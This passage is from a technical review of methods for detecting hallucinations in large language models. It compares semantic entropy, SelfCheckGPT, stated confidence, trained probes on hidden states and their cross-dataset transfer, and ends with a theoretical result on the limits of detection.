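*H* ≈ −(1/*B*) × [*s*(*y*₁) + *s*(*y*₂) + … + *s*(*y*_B)].

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log *p* over all outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula averages over samples without explicit weights because likely answers are sampled more often. With length-normalised scores, the result is not strictly an entropy, but it still rises as the model's answers become less probable.

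This score wrongly treats rewordings of the same answer as different answers. A model may put all its probability on *Frankenstein* having been published in 1818, but divide that probability evenly between four ways of saying so. The entropy over those four sentences is ln 4, or about 1.39, even though they all give the same year.

Semantic entropy removes this problem by grouping the samples by meaning first. In the usual version, an entailment model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers join the same cluster if each implies the other. If *p*(*C*) is the probability of cluster *C*, then

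*SE* = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*),

where the sum runs over all the clusters. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, print the definition in this form. A program that can see token probabilities can add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster. Otherwise it can use the share of samples that fall into the cluster, as Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) do in *From Tokens to Semantics*.

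Suppose that six of ten samples mean 1818, three mean 1823 and one means 1831. The cluster probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

*SE* = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90.

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible with ten samples.

Now suppose that all ten samples give 1820. There is one cluster with a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible score. Ten answers of 1818 would also score 0, so semantic entropy can't distinguish the two cases.

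Semantic entropy is also a score for the question rather than for any one answer. In the example with three clusters, the score is 0.90 whether the user received the common answer, 1818, or the rare one, 1831. A detector that uses this score alone would rate both answers equally likely to be wrong.

Grouping answers by meaning has its own problems. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of the answers "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second but not vice versa, so a strict test that requires implication in both directions puts them in separate clusters and counts a difference in precision as disagreement. A looser test may merge answers that conflict, such as dates a year apart.

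### Why the formula in the survey looks different

Kang and colleagues print the estimator for semantic entropy as

*SE* = −(1/|*C*|) Σ ln *P*(*c* | *x*),

where |*C*| is the number of clusters. This formula takes a plain average over the clusters, whereas the definition weights each cluster by its probability.

The difference probably comes from estimating entropy by averaging over random samples. In the *Frankenstein* example, a program could take −ln *p* for the cluster of each of the ten samples and average the ten numbers. Six of them would be 0.51, three would be 1.20 and one would be 2.30, so the average would again be 0.90. An unweighted average is correct here because the common answer is counted six times. If the program instead lists each distinct cluster once, an unweighted average no longer accounts for how often each answer appeared.

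The next table applies both formulas to ten samples, using the share of samples in each cluster as its probability.

| Samples in each cluster | Weighted definition | Average over clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 | 1.34 |

The choice of definition can change how answers rank as well as the scale of their scores. Under the weighted definition, a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten is more certain than one that splits evenly between two answers. The average over clusters reverses this order, because a single stray sample contributes a large value and counts as much as the other nine together. This is a serious fault in a detector, which has to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

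The same survey gives the weighted form elsewhere, for a method called Self-Detection, which rewords the question five times and calculates the entropy over the clusters of answers. Kang and colleagues ran their experiments with the software library TruthTorchLM and, in describing their set-up, do not specify which form of semantic entropy it used.

### Comparing one answer with the others

SelfCheckGPT scores the answer that the user actually received. In the version with an entailment model, the program takes a sentence *r* from that answer and *N* further samples, and calculates

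score(*r*) = (1/*N*) Σ *P*(sample *n* contradicts *r*).

With the ten samples from before and an entailment model that makes no mistakes, the score is 0.4 if the user received 1818, because four samples contradict it, and 0.9 if the user received 1831, because nine do. Semantic entropy would be the same in both cases. SelfCheckGPT works on sentences, so it can also point to a doubtful part of a long answer.

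Another version needs no entailment model. It builds a simple statistical model from counts of the words and short word sequences in the samples and the original answer, then measures how surprising each word of the original is under that model. A date that appears in only one of the texts gets a high score. Shorinwa and colleagues note that the program can report either the average surprise or the maximum, and the maximum is more likely to reveal a single wrong word.

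Similarity graphs avoid the need to decide whether two answers have the same meaning. Each sample becomes a point, and the program gives every pair a similarity *W*, often from an entailment model, between 0 and 1. It adds up each sample's similarities to get a diagonal matrix *D*, and calculates the normalised Laplacian, a standard description of how a graph is connected:

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2).

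If λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of *L*, the uncertainty score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ). This is a soft count of meanings. When every similarity is 0 or 1, the score is the number of clusters, which is 3 for the *Frankenstein* samples and 1 for ten identical answers. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give a score of 1.33, between one meaning and two, which suits pairs like "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". When the clusters are fully separate, however, the score does not depend on how many samples share each meaning.

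A related score, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix to represent each sample as a point and measures how far the points lie from their centre. Kernel language entropy turns the graph into a matrix whose entropy reflects partial similarities between samples.

Some methods combine token probabilities with sampling. CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about its answer by the average dissimilarity between that answer and the other samples. The product is high only if both are high. If all the samples are identical, the dissimilarity is zero and so is the product, however improbable the tokens were.

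### Asking the model how sure it is

Two methods prompt the model to assess its own answer. P(True) gives the model the question and its answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability of the word "True". Stated (or verbalised) confidence prompts the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Kang and colleagues list both as methods that need only the model's text, but P(True) in this form also needs a token probability, which some commercial services do not provide.

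Stated confidence is often too high. Shorinwa and colleagues report that models mostly give values between 80 and 100, usually multiples of 5, and that larger models do this somewhat less. In one of their examples, a model's answer included the phrase "100% confident" but gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica.

Overconfident scores can still be useful for detecting errors. If a model gives a confidence of 95 for every correct answer and 90 for every wrong one, the 90 is badly inflated, but the lower score still identifies every error and the AUROC is 1.0. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is separate from the ability to rank answers. The evidence on calibration is mixed. Shorinwa and colleagues cite one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probabilities, and others in which methods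 that use token probabilities generally did better.

### Confident false beliefs

The strongest objection to the argument is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. The first premise describes a model that lacks an answer. But a model that has learned a false answer, perhaps because it is common in the training data, can concentrate its probability just as strongly as one that has learned the truth.

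A model can repeat the same error across samples. When Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4 what happened to Google in June 2007, it repeatedly answered that Google announced Android, which happened that November. They list this problem among the main open challenges, under the heading "Consistency is not Factuality", along with a parallel one for entropy. They add that training models with human feedback to be more helpful generally makes their confidence less reliable. They still consider consistency to be often a good predictor of factual correctness when there are enough samples.

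*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the samples had the same meaning, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. To address this, the paper proposes using the raw scores that the model calculates before converting them into probabilities, but most commercial services do not reveal these scores.

Kang and colleagues discuss a narrower version of the problem. If someone asks how many goals Messi has scored this year, the correct answer changes as the year goes on, but a model without access to new information keeps giving the answer it learned, with the same uncertainty score. They also warn that a low temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, can produce agreement between samples that has nothing to do with knowledge. Their formal list of limitations is milder than the one by Shorinwa and colleagues because it has no entry for stable false beliefs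 in general.

The other problems on their list are practical. Most scores have no natural scale, so a semantic entropy of 0.90 does not correspond to any particular chance of error. Most methods are heuristics with no clear link to the theory of uncertainty. Shorinwa and colleagues also concede that few papers examine how many samples a reliable score requires.

### Questions with several right answers

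Spread is also a poor sign of error when a question has more than one right answer. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many people sit on a criminal jury. Legal systems differ, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all correct. A model that gave each of these answers equally often would have a semantic entropy of 1.39, well above the 0.90 of the model that was uncertain about *Frankenstein*.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) confirmed experimentally that when questions had several valid answers, the uncertainty scores of correct responses shifted higher and overlapped more with those of incorrect responses. Uncertainty was lower on unclear questions than on questions the model got wrong, even though the unclear questions didn't specify what the user meant. For example, when asked who won the championship in 2024, a model may consistently give an answer for the same sport.

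Ambiguity can therefore raise or lower a score. A detector could correct for it only by determining why the answers vary or agree.

### Lack of knowledge and inherent ambiguity

Both surveys of uncertainty describe these causes using the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. For example, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, and it answered 6. The digit is 5, which a model with the right training would know. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the question or the world. Their example is tomorrow's temperature, which nobody can predict exactly.

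Shorinwa and colleagues make little use of the distinction after introducing it. They treat uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable and arrange the methods by technique. Kang and colleagues build more on it. They argue that hallucination is closely tied to epistemic uncertainty, and they give a formula from the theory of classification that separates the two. It considers all the models that could plausibly result from training on the same data:

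total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between the models.

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, which statisticians call mutual information, is the epistemic part.

For example, suppose two models each give answers A and B a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, and all of it is aleatoric because the models give the same probabilities. Now suppose one model gives A a probability of 1 and the other gives B a probability of 1. The total is still 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic. Someone who sampled only one model would measure 0.69 nats in the first case and 0 in the second, and would miss the disagreement that indicates missing knowledge.

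Kang and colleagues concede that training several large language models for this purpose costs too much, so researchers usually have only one. Sampling from it estimates that single model's entropy. For this reason, *Semantic Energy* claims that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. But *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* attributes a flat distribution over answers to lack of knowledge and calls it epistemic. Both labels are defensible, because the first is based on the formula and the second on the cause of the uncertainty. A paper's name for a score is therefore not good evidence of what the score detects.

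Kang and colleagues also argue that tests of these methods measure epistemic uncertainty, since they compare the scores with whether the answers are correct. This is true only if each question has one right answer or the dataset lists every right answer. If a dataset listed only 12 for the jury question, a correct answer of 6 would count as wrong, and a detector would get credit for flagging it.

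They acknowledge elsewhere that the two categories may not suit language models, and cite a proposal to add separate ones for an unclear task and for missing context. Newer papers try to measure ambiguity directly. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates it from the possible readings of the question rather than from the answers, because the answers also reflect what the model knows. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tries using such an estimate either to send ambiguous and unambiguous questions to separately trained error predictors or to adjust the uncertainty score itself.

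### The experiments by Kang and colleagues

Kang and colleagues tested 16 methods on three datasets: 1,000 general-knowledge questions with short answers from TriviaQA, 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and, for long answers, the biography prompts from FActScore. The models were LLaMA-3 8B, whose internal states can be inspected, and GPT-4o-mini, which is available only as a service.

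The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods described above. SAR combines the token weights of TokenSAR with the similarity between samples.

| Method | TriviaQA, LLaMA | GSM8K, LLaMA | Biographies, LLaMA | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, GPT | Biographies, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.655 |
| SAR | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.674 | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.671 |
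| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

With LLaMA-3 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.799 on TriviaQA but only 0.682 on biographies. Every method that Kang and colleagues tried on biographies, with either model, scored between 0.635 and 0.717, so the choice of method mattered less than the change from short answers to long ones.

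The prediction–rejection ratio is the accuracy gained by discarding the most uncertain answers, divided by the gain possible with perfect error detection. For semantic entropy with LLaMA-3 8B, it was also lower on biographies (0.403) than on TriviaQA (0.652).

These methods perform worse on long texts partly because a single score, like a single verdict, is a poor fit for a text that mixes true and false claims. Kang and colleagues recommend splitting the text and scoring each claim separately, but they add that the adapted methods still perform worse than on short answers. A claim taken from a biography also has no question attached, so the program has to write one before it can draw new samples, and this step can introduce further errors.

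No method in the table is best in every case. Stated confidence was the best method on biographies for both models, but it was close to guessing for LLaMA on mathematics. P(True) improved from 0.654 to 0.833 on mathematics when the model changed. The highest scores for LLaMA on the short-answer datasets came from two detectors trained on labelled answers, LARS and the probe SAPLMA.

The main gap in Kang and colleagues' description of these experiments is that they do not name the measure used to label answers as correct or incorrect. They explain that word-overlap measures such as ROUGE can miss equivalent answers and that a language model acting as a judge can be biased. Different labels can change the scores considerably, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods within the table than for predicting performance elsewhere.

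### Tests from 2026

Both models in those experiments date from 2024. Newer tests cover more methods and more recent models, and most give a less favourable picture.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. It used older models (Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) in order to use RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the unsupported parts of those models' answers. For the same model, the ranking of the scores on one task barely predicted their ranking on another. The rank correlation was about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

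Uncertainty was least useful on RAGTruth, where the task was to stay faithful to a supplied text. With the larger Llama 2 model, counting the tokens in an answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any uncertainty score, because longer answers had more room for unsupported statements. Weak results on such tasks are also to be expected in principle, because an answer can be unfaithful by adding a true statement that is missing from the text, and the reasoning that links disagreement between samples to error gives no grounds for expecting the model to be unsure of that statement.

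In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same prompts, answers and labels for every detector. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and the sampling methods used five samples per question. The next table shows the average AUROC over the question-answering datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
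| Self-evaluation, a form of P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

Perplexity needs only one answer, yet it outperformed semantic entropy with all four models. This weakens the case for generating extra samples without first trying perplexity. It does not show that grouping by meaning is a mistake, because five samples give only a coarse picture of a distribution, and the average includes multiple-choice tests, where an answer can be a bare option label with little meaning for an entailment model to compare.

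The figures for weak methods may also be too high. None of the more than 500 scores in the benchmark's main table is below 0.5, although a detector that is guessing should fall below that value about half the time. The benchmark may have reversed the scores of any detector that rated correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that semantic entropy did this on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, though the study had only 600 answers.

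Among these tests, those by Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY use the most recent models. They tested three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy performed about as well as guessing on four datasets and reached only about 0.62 on the other three.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Entropy of graded similarities | Variation in token confidence |
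|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Multi-step Wikipedia questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The immediate cause was that all samples often fell into one cluster, which makes semantic entropy zero. Among the questions that the models got wrong, this happened for 39% of the ambiguous questions and up to 99% of the financial summaries.

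Pawar and colleagues' results don't establish that newer models are nearly always confident when they are wrong, because their method may have grouped together answers that disagreed. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and merged answers whose similarity exceeded a threshold, rather than clustering them with an entailment model. Two sentences that differ in one digit can be very similar by this measure, and many errors in their data were of that kind, such as a date with the wrong year.

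The second column of scores supports this explanation for some datasets. Its method uses the same similarities without a threshold, and it scored 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on the cheques, where semantic entropy was no better than guessing. The samples for those two datasets must have differed in ways that the clustering discarded. Graded similarities helped much less on the reading-comprehension and finance questions, so the wrong answers there probably agreed closely.

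The method in the last column measures how much the average log-probability of the tokens varies between samples. It normally also uses the entropy over the most likely alternatives for each token, but the GPT-5.4 service returned only one candidate per token. Without the entropy component, the method still beat semantic entropy on all seven datasets. The differences between the leading methods are uncertain, because the datasets have only 30 to 200 questions and the best method's margin of error always overlapped with at least one other method's.

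Sampling at a higher temperature did not reliably fix the problem of samples agreeing on a wrong answer. When Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, the score of a trained combination of token and sampling signals rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on the multi-step questions but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on the ambiguous ones. Token probabilities also missed some of these errors. Depending on the dataset, 21–56% of the wrong answers on which all samples agreed had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer.

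## Detectors trained on internal states and labelled errors

Uncertainty scores miss many errors that a model repeats with confidence. A detector can instead learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Some of these detectors use only the text, while others, called probes, use numbers recorded inside a language model as it processes the text.

### How researchers train a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. The list has 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. Most layers also contain several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns attention weights, which add up to 1, to that token and the ones before it. These weights determine how much each of those tokens contributes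 to the new hidden state.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on ten datasets in four steps:

1. They gave a model questions with known answers and saved its responses.
2. They labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer.
3. They recorded the hidden state *h* at one layer and one token.
4. They fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from *h*.

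A common choice of classifier is logistic regression:

*P*(wrong) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

How well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token's hidden state it reads. In a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the hidden state at "Hartford" is the most useful. With Mistral 7B Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer itself raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics problems. The best score from token probabilities on TriviaQA was 0.75. Orgad and colleagues needed another language model to find the answer in each response, however, and they dropped the questions for which that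 model failed.

### What different probes learn from

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, which trains a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden state at the last token. They took most of the true statements from tables of facts and made false ones by swapping in a random value, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34 instead of 1. To test whether SAPLMA worked on unfamiliar topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

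Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results closely. With a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, accuracy averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 on chemical elements to 0.92 on cities. With OPT-6.7B, accuracy was 0.71 on the same kind of statements but 0.64 on sentences OPT had generated. Servedio and colleagues object that a random falsehood, such as a zebra that flies, is unlike the errors a model tends to make.

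Lookback Lens uses attention weights and looks for text that the supplied source does not support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculate a ratio for each attention head at each new token:

*LR* = *A*(context) / [*A*(context) + *A*(new)],

where *A*(context) is the average weight on a token of the source and *A*(new) is the average weight on a token the model has already written. Suppose the source has 200 tokens with an average weight of 0.002 and the model has written 100 tokens with an average weight of 0.006. The ratio is 0.25, although the source receives 40% of the total attention. Averaging per token stops a long source from raising the ratio just by its length.

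Each token has one ratio for each of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 attention heads. The program averages each head's ratios over a span of text and applies logistic regression to the averages. GPT-4o labelled the training examples, and its labels agreed with human judgement on 97% of 70 sampled summaries.

Kossen and colleagues (2024) train semantic entropy probes to predict a question's semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, which requires no correctness labels. Once trained, a probe needs only one answer to the question. But because the probe predicts uncertainty, a false answer that the model repeats every time counts as a low-risk example in training.

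HaloScope, from Du and colleagues (2024), uses patterns in the hidden states of unlabelled answers to estimate which ones are probably hallucinated, then trains a classifier on those estimates. MIND, also from 2024, trains without human labels too. Li and colleagues included all four hidden-state methods in their OpenHalDet benchmark. The methods' average AUROCs on question answering were as follows.

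| Detector | Training signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Labelled answers | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND | Unlabelled text | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Semantic entropy | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| HaloScope | Unlabelled answers | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.566 |

Labels gave SAPLMA a large advantage over HaloScope, but MIND did better than SAPLMA with two of the four models. Oddly, on Llama 3.1 8B the semantic entropy probe did far better than semantic entropy, which scored 0.625. A score based on five samples is noisy, and a probe trained on many such scores may have averaged out some of the noise.

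### Classifiers that mark the wrong words

LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski released in 2025, is a text classifier that takes in the source and the answer and marks words in the answer that the source doesn't support. It uses no hidden states from the model that wrote the answer. They trained it on RAGTruth, which has nearly 18,000 responses from six models.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measured how well the larger version of the classifier identifies responses that contain an error, when each response is given the highest score of any of its tokens. The AUROC was 0.864 overall, but ranged from 0.746 on summaries to 0.897 on reports written from data. A classifier of this kind works with any model's text, but it can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never said.

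Probes can also mark individual words. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained them to flag false names, dates and citations as a model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, supplied the labels, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if the search refuted it or found too little information, so some entities with that label may be true.

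A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, against 0.714 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the language model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.905, but can also change what the model writes. The probe with these components detected 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones.

### Correlation with correctness and knowledge of truth

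A probe's high AUROC shows that the model's activations correlate with correctness in the test data. It does not establish that the model represents truth or that the probe will work on other data, although people discussing probes often make these inferences.

Even the correlation can arise simply because hallucination rates differ between tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, point out that Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of RAGTruth's reports from data, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flagged every report and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, close to the published scores on the same responses for SAPLMA (0.704) and a semantic entropy probe (0.714).

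Dubanowska and colleagues also showed that a simple probe could recognise the report task perfectly, probably because its prompts contain data in a distinctive format. Their own logistic regression scored 0.795 on all of RAGTruth but only 0.64–0.69 within each task. Its output therefore had some correlation with correctness within tasks, but the overall score made that correlation look much stronger.

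A probe that detects truth should handle negation, classifying "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false. Dubanowska and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences. SAPLMA had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth only in sentences like those in its training data.

Orgad and colleagues have better evidence that activations contain information about correctness. They sampled 30 answers to each question and had a probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, so the probe was picking out correct answers that the model seldom gave.

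Orgad and colleagues trained other probes to predict how a model's answers would vary over the 30 samples. These probes were worse at recognising stable errors, with an AUROC of only 0.59–0.67 for questions on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, compared with 0.84–0.90 for questions with many different answers. Probes may therefore share some of the weakness of uncertainty scores on repeated errors.

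### Transfer to other data

The hardest test is to train a detector on one dataset and apply it to another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) ran this test across six areas of knowledge on classifiers based on individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. The table compares that study with three of the studies above.

| Detector | Change of data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
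|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth to SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA, Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth to SQuAD | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| Hidden-state classifier, Chuang and colleagues | Question answering to summaries | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Lookback Lens, Chuang and colleagues | Question answering to summaries | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Neuron classifier, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | One area of knowledge to another | 0.783 | 0.563 |
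| Linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues | General long answers to medical ones | 0.854 | 0.856 |

The collapse on SQuAD may have happened because the probes had partly learned to recognise RAGTruth's report task, which SQuAD does not have. Lookback Lens's score fell less than that of the hidden-state classifier, which had nearly memorised its training data. Both scored much higher when given spans with boundaries already marked (0.853 and 0.836 after transfer), but these boundaries are not available to a detector in practical use.

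The two columns of scores come from different test data, so part of any drop may be due to harder data. Obeso and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing probes on the same test set. On long answers, a probe trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers. On short answers, the probe trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below the one trained on short answers.

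Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on all ten of their datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but the researchers had replaced any score below 0.5 with one minus that score, so 0.4 became 0.6 and a probe that ranked answers backwards counted as a success. The probes scored little better than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

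Later results mostly agree. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither its new method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred robustly when trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third. *HACK* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with its probes losing less than 5% when the prompts that elicited the errors changed, but changing the prompts is a much smaller shift than moving to a new task.

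The medical result from Obeso and colleagues is also favourable, but the answers were again long and the labels came from the same procedure. Their probes also did well on mathematics. The linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.845 there, although it was trained on names and dates. Varied training data may help, but nobody can tell in advance which new tasks a probe will work on.

### What the rankings leave out

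Comparisons that rank trained detectors highest seldom report these drawbacks alongside the scores. Li and colleagues conclude that detectors with access to internal states can score highest, but in their main comparison they train and test each detector within the same dataset. On question answering, SAPLMA scored 0.05 to 0.14 higher than perplexity, which needs no training. Most of the losses in the transfer table are larger than that, so perplexity could easily score higher on unfamiliar data.

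Kang and colleagues warn in the background section of their survey that deep learning models can be confidently wrong on data unlike their training data. This also applies to LARS and SAPLMA, the trained detectors that lead the survey's short-answer results for LLaMA-3 8B. A single score per dataset cannot show how much of that lead would remain on other data. The scores that Alansari and Luqman collect have the same limitation.

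Belikova and Rykov come closest to addressing the problem. They treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together and call for explicit tests of generalisation. Readers still have to consult the individual studies for the size of the loss.

### Reading an answer through a second model

Ordinary probes need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Companies with closed models do not provide these, so Rathmayr and colleagues pass the source, question and finished answer through a separate open model. They average its hidden states over the answer and apply logistic regression to the result.

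They first had to limit how much the classifier could memorise. With all 5,120 numbers from Qwen2.5 14B, it had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training data and 0.801 on the test data. Combining the numbers into 512 values raised the test AUROC to 0.894. Stronger penalties on large weights worked about as well.

Part of that 0.894 is due to differences in error rates between tasks and models. The average within tasks was 0.859, still well above the within-task scores of Dubanowska and colleagues, although the two studies used answers from different models. Leaving one of the six answer-writing models out of the training data changed the score by at most about 0.02. Changing the dataset had a larger effect. On HaluEval, the probes scored 0.837–0.943 on question answering but only 0.643–0.704 on summaries.

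A probe of this kind shows that a second model processes supported and unsupported text differently, which is closer to what an entailment model does. It cannot show that the model that wrote the answer "knew" it was wrong, because it does not use that model's hidden states. It also raises a doubt about ordinary probes, since some of their signal may come from the text rather than from anything private to the model. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on the original models' hidden states under the same conditions, so how much of the signal comes from the text is unknown.

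Without a source document, the second model must rely on its own knowledge. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes usually lost only 0.02–0.04 in AUROC on text from other models, but that probes did better on larger models and on text from smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a small model may not know enough to recognise a larger model's true statements. This seriously limits the use of a weaker open model to check a leading closed one.

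In Lookback Lens, Chuang and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer by applying a classifier trained on the attention weights of Llama 2 7B to those of Llama 2 13B. To do this, they had to fit a mapping from the 13B model's 1,600 heads to the 7B model's 1,024. On summaries with marked spans, the transferred classifier scored 0.735, compared with 0.840 for one trained directly on the 13B model.

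### Correct examples and labelled errors in theory

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask what an ideal detector could learn from true statements alone. They assume a countable set of statements and a countable list of possible worlds, each of which is the set of statements true in it. One world, *K*, is the real one. They treat a language model as the set *G* of statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K*.

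At each step, the detector receives a true statement, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector can make finitely many checks of whether a statement belongs to a particular world or to *G*, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It has unlimited computing power. It succeeds if, for every possible *K*, *G* and order of statements, its guesses are correct from some point onwards.

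Karbasi and colleagues prove that a hallucination detector trained only on true statements exists exactly when a learner could identify *K*, the set of all true statements, from the same examples. Angluin showed in 1980 that few collections of candidate sets for *K* allow this.

For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world *n*, only the first *n* statements are true, and in one further world they all are. The model can produce every statement. An adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector flags a hallucination, which it must eventually do because world 1 could be the real one. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector flags a hallucination again, and so on forever. The full list contains every statement, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector keeps flagging hallucinations.

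Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which world *i* contains the multiples of *i*, and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. One does exist, because the smallest number in the list eventually equals *i*, which identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.

The proof works in both directions. If a learner can identify *K*, a detector can compare each of the model's statements with it. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can discard every world that lacks a true statement seen so far. It then runs the detector on each remaining world, as if that world were a model's output, and discards those the detector flags. The earliest world left on the list is eventually *K*.

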